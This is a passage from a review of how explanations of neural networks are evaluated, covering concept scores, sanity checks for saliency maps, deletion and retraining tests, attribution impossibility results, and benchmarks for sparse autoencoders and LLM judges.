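The researchers tested ICS on the red and green bars that Goyal and colleagues had used. The network predicted orientation and ignored colour, but TCAV again rated colour as significant in two of three layers. ICS for colour was close to 0, and ICS for orientation was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

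Schrouff and colleagues produce a global explanation by averaging ICS over a class. This gave better results than TCAV on two sets of artificial images, but opposite effects can still cancel out. Averaging over equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars, for example, would make orientation look as irrelevant as colour. Network A's scores for stripes would also average 0 within the zebra class, so a user would also need to check the spread of the local scores.

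Schrouff and colleagues plotted this spread for 100 real zebra photographs. In three they picked by hand, the closer the zebra was to the camera, the higher the score for stripes and the lower the score for "horse". The effect is milder than in the invented example, since they report only that stripes mattered less at a distance.

They also explained the class "basketball". The ball, hoop, floor and jerseys all had a TCAV score of 1, but the ball had the highest average ICS. ACE had ranked jerseys above the ball, but for a different network trained on the same collection of photographs. A global explanation of one network may therefore not hold for another, even if both recognise the same class.

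The user study looks like the strongest argument for combining global and local explanations. Seventy-eight machine-learning researchers and practitioners guessed whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". They were right 69% of the time with no explanation, 65% with a global explanation and 82% with both kinds.

However, the local explanation was for the same picture participants were judging. Because ICS comes from the network's zebra score, a high value suggests a high score, which partly gives away the answer. Colin and colleagues had hidden explanations during their tests to avoid this. Nobody saw local explanations alone, so this study can't show whether the global one added anything. On the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

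ICS also inherits the weaknesses of CAVs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adds that this combination doesn't show where in the picture a concept appears or how concepts interact across layers.

### Patterns that disappear in other data

A global explanation can be right about every example a researcher has examined and still fail on a new collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, when they studied what individual neurons in the last layer of BERT responded to. BERT is a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking out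 documents, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Each set had a clear pattern, so a researcher with only one of the three collections could easily have labeled the neuron with confidence. To find out how common this was, the researchers looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions in BERT's activations, using four collections of text. For comparison, they included sets of ten random sentences. Two people checked each set without knowing which kind it was. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

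The result for random directions is the most worrying, because it means a clear pattern is no evidence that a direction is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it partly to how BERT groups similar sentences together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours, and therefore similar. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the neighbours change with the collection.

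They distinguish a global concept, which becomes more common along a direction in every collection of text, from a dataset-level concept, which does so in only one. As a rough test, they measured whether a word steadily became more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of the pairs of neurons and words in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia collections, but only 7.4% in both, where about 6% would be expected by chance. Some directions may have a global meaning, but most patterns a researcher finds in one collection won't appear in another.

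The annotators saw only the ten strongest examples, and BERT is an old model. But researchers also usually label SAE features from strongly activating texts, so they should check those labels on other kinds of text.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so researchers have recently asked how much of it recurs in others. Many of them study circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each example $i$, the circuit $C_i$ contained the 10% of units with the most influence on the answer. The task's circuit $S$ contained the units that appeared in at least half of the examples. They measured how much of a typical example's circuit the task's circuit covered:

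$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

When the units were large components, such as whole MLPs, median reuse was 88.6%. But removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks almost as much as its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points in accuracy, so the circuit was general but explained little about the particular task. With single neurons as units, the difference was 29.4 points, but reuse was only 3.9%. SAE features, which Li and Subramani tested in one model, were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

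Some of this variation is natural, because different science questions need different facts. The choice of method also matters. Two methods' circuits for the same task had less in common than one of the methods' circuits for different tasks.

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small language models for a task of copying a repeated sequence, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare words also worked with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. However, they examined connections between whole components, so features could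 still vary in ways that matter.

In other cases, the mechanism does seem to change. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2, the circuits fell into groups by the order of the names, and attention heads in different groups received different information. In another small model, Pythia, the groups depended on smaller changes in wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that passive sentences mostly formed their own group in two newer models, but the two name orders shared one. Researchers therefore can't assume that a distinction that matters in one model will matter in another.

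Results on attribution graphs are similarly mixed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment over 100 prompts. The graphs differed in their outer parts, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This suggests that the graphs share a common core, though if a random feature is very rare, one that appears 21 times as often may still be missing from most graphs.

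*Circuit-Diff* (2026) proposes combining graphs for different wordings of the same fact. If a feature has the score $\Phi(p)$ on prompt $p$, its combined score over $m$ prompts is

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Setting $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$ favours features that recur across prompts, while $\rho = 2$ favours features that are strong on a few. For example, a feature that scores 1 on each of four prompts gets 1 under both settings, but a feature that scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other three gets 0.25 with $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and 2 with $\rho = 2$. Reporting both scores is better than reporting a single average. However, the method first discards any feature that moves in different directions on different prompts. This reduces noise, but it would also remove a feature that behaved like the stripes.

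Automation makes it easier to collect attribution graphs, but not necessarily to generalise from them. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model rated how interesting 1,000 annotated graphs were, and the researchers reviewed the top ten by hand. They considered two worth presenting, and each explained only one prompt.

### Testing a global explanation

One common form of global explanation is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, write that researchers usually check the simple model by applying it to test data and comparing its performance with the original's. This check is too weak, because two models that are each 90% accurate could disagree on 20% of cases. A sound test has to compare the two models' answers case by case, on data from sources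 not used to build the explanation.

The researchers should first state where the explanation is meant to hold. "Stripes raise the zebra score" is a claim about all zebra photographs, and it is false for the distant shots. A corrected version might be that stripes raise the score when the zebra fills more than a third of the picture and lower it otherwise. To test this, the researchers would collect new photographs from zoos, safaris and wildlife cameras, predict whether the stripes raise or lower the score in each one, and then remove some of the stripes to check. They could also crop the same distant photograph more and more tightly. If distance is the reason, the effect should change from negative to positive as the zebra fills more of the frame.

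Researchers should count the exceptions separately for each source and distance, so that failures in a small group aren't masked by good results from a large group of easy photographs. If 300 random photographs of one kind produce no exceptions, the true rate for that kind is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence, but this limit doesn't apply to kinds they didn't sample. They should also repeat the test with random directions, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions can look just as meaningful.

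For language models, researchers could extend the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's Texas features with California features and the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers would choose features from one set of prompts, then make similar swaps for many other states and in new wordings. The share of swaps that produce the predicted capital would show how far the explanation holds, as long as the researchers count every prompt, including those whose graphs made no sense.

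## Can the quality of an explanation be measured?

If an explanation predicts which capital a model will name after a researcher swaps some of its features, she can score the explanation by counting how often the model names that capital. A saliency map is harder to score because it implies much less. If it highlights the grass around a dog, the map may be wrong, or the network may actually rely on grass. People can't create labels to check the map against, because the photograph shows them the dog but not what the network computed. If they already knew what it computed, they wouldn't need the map.

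Even complete knowledge of a model may not give one correct explanation of its output. Suppose an alarm sounds when it detects smoke or heat, and it detects both. The alarm would still sound if only one of them were removed, so neither mattered under one reasonable definition, while they share the credit equally under another.

How good an explanation is also depends on who it is for. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Its engineers may want a detailed explanation for safety work, while its driver needs one short enough to use on the road.

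Researchers have therefore developed indirect tests. They damage the network and check whether the explanation changes, build networks when they already know how those networks reach their outputs, or delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and see how the output changes.

### Damaging the network

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until no learned weights were left. At each stage, they made a new map for the same picture and measured how similar it was to the original map.

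They also shuffled the training labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, and its accuracy on new pictures is no better than guessing. If maps for CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they couldn't be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Plain derivative maps and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers of weights the researchers randomised. This popular method also computes derivatives, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives a cleaner picture. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, software that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network. A person would probably find such a map convincing, because she expects a bird classifier to respond to the outline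 of a bird.

Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. The bird was still recognisable in its maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when the researchers included the signs, although the maps still looked similar without them. Someone who views these maps in a single colour, without the signs, could therefore mistake a randomised network's map for a genuine one.

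### The dispute over randomisation

A map can also stay the same for a good reason. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains nothing but the digit. A network with random weights may therefore respond to the digit, as a trained network should. The two maps would then match even if the method worked perfectly.

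They designed tasks in which the trained network would have to rely on a different part of the image. In one, they pasted together two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a particular group, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation marked both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, and the maps highlighted whichever one each network had learned to name.

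These examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They are weaker evidence that it does so reliably, because Yona and Greenfeld mostly present maps for the reader to judge by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. More usefully, Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both guided backpropagation and plain derivatives pass a carefully designed version of the test, passing it does little to show which is better.

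Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a way to pass without explaining anything. One common measure of similarity between two maps, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares them patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the pixel scores in the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C_2$ is 0.01. Two related patches with a covariance of 0.8 score 0.80, while two patches of unrelated noise score 0.005. Since lower similarity counts as better on this test, a method that returns random noise does extremely well. Plain derivatives are noisy in deep networks, so part of their success may have come from the noise.

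The randomised network may also be less damaged than it seems. Many image networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then stay much the same, and would score poorly on the test as a result.

Several of these researchers had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which also does badly on the randomisation test, so they had a stake in the outcome. But their argument about noise doesn't depend on which method they prefer. They accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations, and recommend using the test only to check whether the explanations change at all. A method whose maps never change on any task has failed, but a larger change doesn't make a method better.

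### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a network whose predictions depend on features they already know. The TCAV group made an early attempt using captions with varying noise. Yang and Kim (2019) did this more systematically in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They cut out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. This produced 100,000 pictures, with each kind of object appearing equally often in each kind of scene.

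They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. To check that the networks had learned different things, they removed the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good explanation should therefore give the object's pixels much more importance for the object network. If $G(f)$ is the average importance a method gives those pixels for network $f$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model contrast score is

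$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

The score is the difference between a method's values for the two networks. A method that gives 0.7 for the object network and 0.6 for the scene network therefore scores only 0.1, even though 0.7 seems good by itself. Because the score is a difference, a method also can't score well by rating everything as unimportant.

TCAV had the highest contrast, with Grad-CAM close behind. Both also did best in a finer test, in which Yang and Kim varied how informative a dog was about the scene. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when dogs had appeared only in bamboo forests during training, but only from 95% to 93% when dogs had appeared in every kind of scene. The scores from TCAV and Grad-CAM tracked these differences closely, while those from the other methods barely changed.

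This is good evidence that TCAV can measure how much a concept matters, but the conditions were favourable, and Kim had helped invent TCAV. Yang and Kim trained the "dog" CAV on 100 of the benchmark's own pictures with dogs and 100 without, so the examples closely resembled the test pictures, and few users have examples like that.

Their other two scores use a single network. One measures how often a method gives the pasted object less importance than the scenery it covers, which is correct for the scene network. For the other, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's output. For over 80% of the pictures, most methods still gave that region much more importance with the dog than without it. The exceptions were plain derivatives and Grad-CAM, which also did best on the scenery score. Neither score applies to TCAV, because it doesn't explain single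 pictures.

Plain derivatives therefore did well on two scores but badly on contrast. Yang and Kim conclude that users should choose the score that matters for their purpose. They also admit that success on pasted objects doesn't guarantee correct explanations of natural photographs. The benchmark tests only for features that get too much credit, so it wouldn't detect when a map leaves out something the network relies on.

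### Deleting what the map marks

Few users can train a new network just to test an explanation, but a deletion test works with the network they already have. It covers the patches that a map ranks highest, one after another, and records the network's confidence in its original answer. If those patches mattered to the answer, confidence should fall quickly.

Suppose a network is 90% confident that a photograph shows a bird. Map A ranks a patch of sky first, then the beak, then the wing. Map B ranks the beak first, then the wing, then the sky. Covering the patches with grey squares in map A's order gives confidences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.40. Map B's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.525. A lower mean indicates a better explanation, so map A seems better.

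That is odd, because A ranked empty sky first. But a grey square in the sky has hard edges unlike anything in the training pictures, and the network may have reacted to those. The bird's beak is also grey, so a grey square there changed very little. To check, we could fill each hole from a blurred copy of the photograph instead.

| Patches covered | Grey, order A | Grey, order B | Blurred, order A | Blurred, order B |
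|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Blurred sky still looks like sky, so covering it has no effect, and B now ranks higher. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches because they keep a picture's colours while removing its texture, and they acknowledge that a different filling would give different measurements. Blurred patches aren't neutral either, because they would barely affect a network that recognises birds mainly by colour.

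In their own deletion test on 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly did better than plain derivatives and integrated gradients. This nearly reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. Each test has a known bias, so neither ranking establishes which methods are more faithful.

### Retraining after the deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which tests methods that rank pixels by importance. ROAR ranks the pixels of every picture with the method under test, replaces the top-ranked share with a constant value, and trains a new network on the altered pictures. This training should make the new network familiar with the replaced pixels. If its accuracy still falls, the original pixels contained information that it couldn't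 find elsewhere. Many popular methods were no better than ranking the pixels at random.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on small photographs. With rankings from integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM's rankings did much better.

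Retraining removes one objection but raises another, because the accuracy is now measured on a different network. Suppose a network classifies pictures by their captions and ignores the objects. A perfect map would mark the captions. Once we delete them and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the objects instead, and its accuracy stays high. The perfect map would then count as useless under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature is gone. ROAR is therefore better at measuring where the information in a dataset lies than which information a particular network used.

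ROAR also seems to give blurry maps higher scores. In the 2021 work, the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, and its score rose to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this as a persistent bias that also affects a related test, ROAD. One likely reason is that a network can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing region. Removing the broad areas marked by a blurry map would then destroy more information, even if the map were less precise.

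The computation required is a further obstacle. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), researchers tested eight methods at five levels of deletion, with three repeats of each, which meant training 120 networks. They did not attempt this on ImageNet.

### When scores and methods disagree

An explanation method that does well on most tests may still not be a good method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Richard Tomsett and colleagues evaluated scores for saliency maps using methods from psychological testing, where examiners who measure the same ability should rank candidates in a similar order. They found the scores unreliable. The ranking of saliency methods could change from one picture to the next, and scores meant to measure the same quality could disagree.

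Explanations from different methods also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper traces many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline a method compares the input to.

Integrated gradients shows how much this can matter. It multiplies the output's average sensitivity to each pixel by the difference between that pixel and a baseline. If the baseline is a black image, that difference is zero for every black pixel, so a zebra's black stripes get no credit even if the network relies on them. With a white baseline, the white stripes get none. Both maps are correct answers to slightly different questions, so the user can't use a test of quality to choose between them until she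 decides which question she is asking. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, which seems a sensible minimum.

### What some attributions can never show

Better tests won't help if an explanation lacks the information its reader wants. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a result of this kind for methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, as a neural network could.

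Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the scores may be unable to tell how the output would respond if a feature changed. Let sensitivity be the chance that she correctly detects some behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the chance that she correctly rules it out when the model doesn't. In the worst case over possible models,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

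Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

An attribution can satisfy completeness and still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income alone. The baseline income of €20,000 gets a score of 0.3, and an applicant who earns €40,000 gets 0.6. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference, $0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$. In one version of the model, the score rises to 0.7 at €45,000, and in another it falls to 0.5. The applicant would see the same attribution in both versions and would probably conclude that a pay rise would help, but in the second version a rise to €45,000 would lower her score.

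Sarpong and Commey interpret the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But in this example every complete method agrees on 0.3, and that doesn't help the applicant. The theorem is more of a warning against using an attribution to answer a question it wasn't designed for.

The result concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be informative for the models people actually train. It doesn't apply to a linear model, where the applicant can calculate the exact effect of a pay rise from the weights. It also doesn't apply to plain derivatives, because they aren't complete, and they correctly show whether a very small change would raise or lower the model's output. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to run the model again with an income of €45,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the task precisely and then testing the model's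 behaviour directly.

### Benchmarks for language models

Researchers who study language models have responded to these problems by using many scores at once. *SAEBench* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) grades sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on eight measures, including how well a few features capture a known concept and whether removing features can make a model forget a subject. In tests of more than 200 SAEs of eight designs, improvements on the usual measures, such as accurate reconstruction with few active features, did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

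For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures. But they were much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features, and their lead grew with dictionary size. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would have ruled them out. Many of the benchmark's tests start from concepts the researchers chose, so it can't show whether an SAE would reveal something nobody had thought of. Peng and colleagues consider such discoveries the best reason to use an SAE.

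The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in the same year, has two parts. One compares methods for finding circuits by keeping only the proposed circuit working and measuring how much of the model's performance on a task remains. This is a deletion test inside the network, so the result again depends on what replaces the missing parts. The best methods either estimated each component's influence on the output or learned directly which components to keep.

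In the other part, researchers look for where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the digit to carry in an addition. They replace it with the one from a different prompt and check whether the answer changes as it should. The best method, distributed alignment search, learns the location from examples of the intermediate result. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. Like AxBench, this test favours methods that researchers train for a concept they have already named. It also measures only whether a method finds the right place, not whether a person understands what happens there.

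### Scoring the labels

Scores for feature labels seem closer to what a reader wants, because they measure how well a language model can use a label to predict when the feature will be active. But the scores depend heavily on which passages the model is given.

An overly broad label can easily get a good score when the test uses random text, because most random text has nothing to do with a feature's subject. For example, a feature might respond only to apples but have the label "fruit". A tester shows the language model ten passages about apples and ten random passages, none of which mentions fruit. The model uses the label to predict whether the feature is active on each passage and gets all 20 right, so the label scores 100%. If the tester replaces five of the random passages with passages about bananas, the model wrongly predicts that the feature is active on all five, and the score drops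 to 75%.

A high score may also not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied Adebayo's idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and the features' labels scored about as well as those for trained models.

Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies here too. A random network still receives different numbers for different words, so it can have a genuine feature for "apple" without having learned anything about apples. The label is then correct, but a high average score for such labels isn't enough to show what a model learned in training. Researchers who want to know that need to compare their scores with those from a random network.

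### Language models as judges

Some researchers now ask a language model to grade explanations. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four models classify pictures and explain their answers in formats ranging from ordinary sentences to formal logic. Another model, a small version of GPT-5, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including how easily a non-expert could understand it, whether everything it described was visible in the picture, and whether its counts were correct.

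To check the judge, three of the researchers rated a sample of 192 explanations, with two people rating each one. The table gives the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human ratings for some of the qualities.

| Quality | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Mentions the important things in the picture | 0.74 |
| Comprehensible to non-experts | 0.73 |
| Distinguishes the chosen class from the others | 0.66 |
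| Claims nothing that isn't in the picture | 0.38 |
| Counts correctly | 0.23 |

The result for comprehensibility is encouraging, but researchers judged what non-experts would understand. Explanations in ordinary sentences and lists also averaged at least 4.9 out of 5, against about 4.0 for formal logic, so much of the agreement could come from noticing that formal logic is hard to read. A judge that gives nearly all clearly written explanations full marks would be little help to a developer choosing between two of them.

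Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues argue that the low correlation for invented claims doesn't make the judge unreliable, because most explanations scored near 5 and their scores differed too little to rank them well. That may be right, but it also means the study can't show that the judge detects the rare explanation that describes something false. For counting, the scores from two different judges were only weakly correlated, at 0.17.

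A more basic limitation is that the judge sees the picture and the explanation, but not the computation that produced the answer. If a model recognises a flower by its background but its explanation clearly and accurately describes the petals, the judge will find every claim in the picture and give the explanation a high rating, even though it is wrong about how the model recognised the flower.

### Does any score predict usefulness?

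The evidence so far is discouraging. Colin and colleagues found that maps with better deletion scores were no better at helping people predict a model's answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better reconstruction scores were not reliably better at practical tasks. A judge can agree with researchers about which explanations are easy to read, but Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues did not test whether people made better decisions with the explanations the judge preferred.

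These results don't rule out such a score. Most studies compare only a handful of methods, so they could easily miss a moderate relationship. With six methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.45 for 20 methods.

A convincing study would therefore need around 20 methods and several tasks with known answers, such as predicting a model's outputs or finding planted faults. The researchers would calculate every automatic score before anyone saw the explanations. They would then measure how much each method helped people, and check whether a score that predicted this benefit on some tasks also predicted it on tasks they had set aside. The results would fill in part of the large table of methods and tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017.

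The researchers should also include some fake explanations, such as the output of an edge detector, random noise and maps made for a different network. Any score worth using should rank these near the bottom. But the fakes should both score badly and help nobody, so they would create a correlation between score and helpfulness by themselves and make a weak score look better than it is. The researchers would have to calculate the correlation again with only the genuine methods. If it disappeared, developers could still use the score to reject worthless explanations, but they would need tests with people to choose among the rest.
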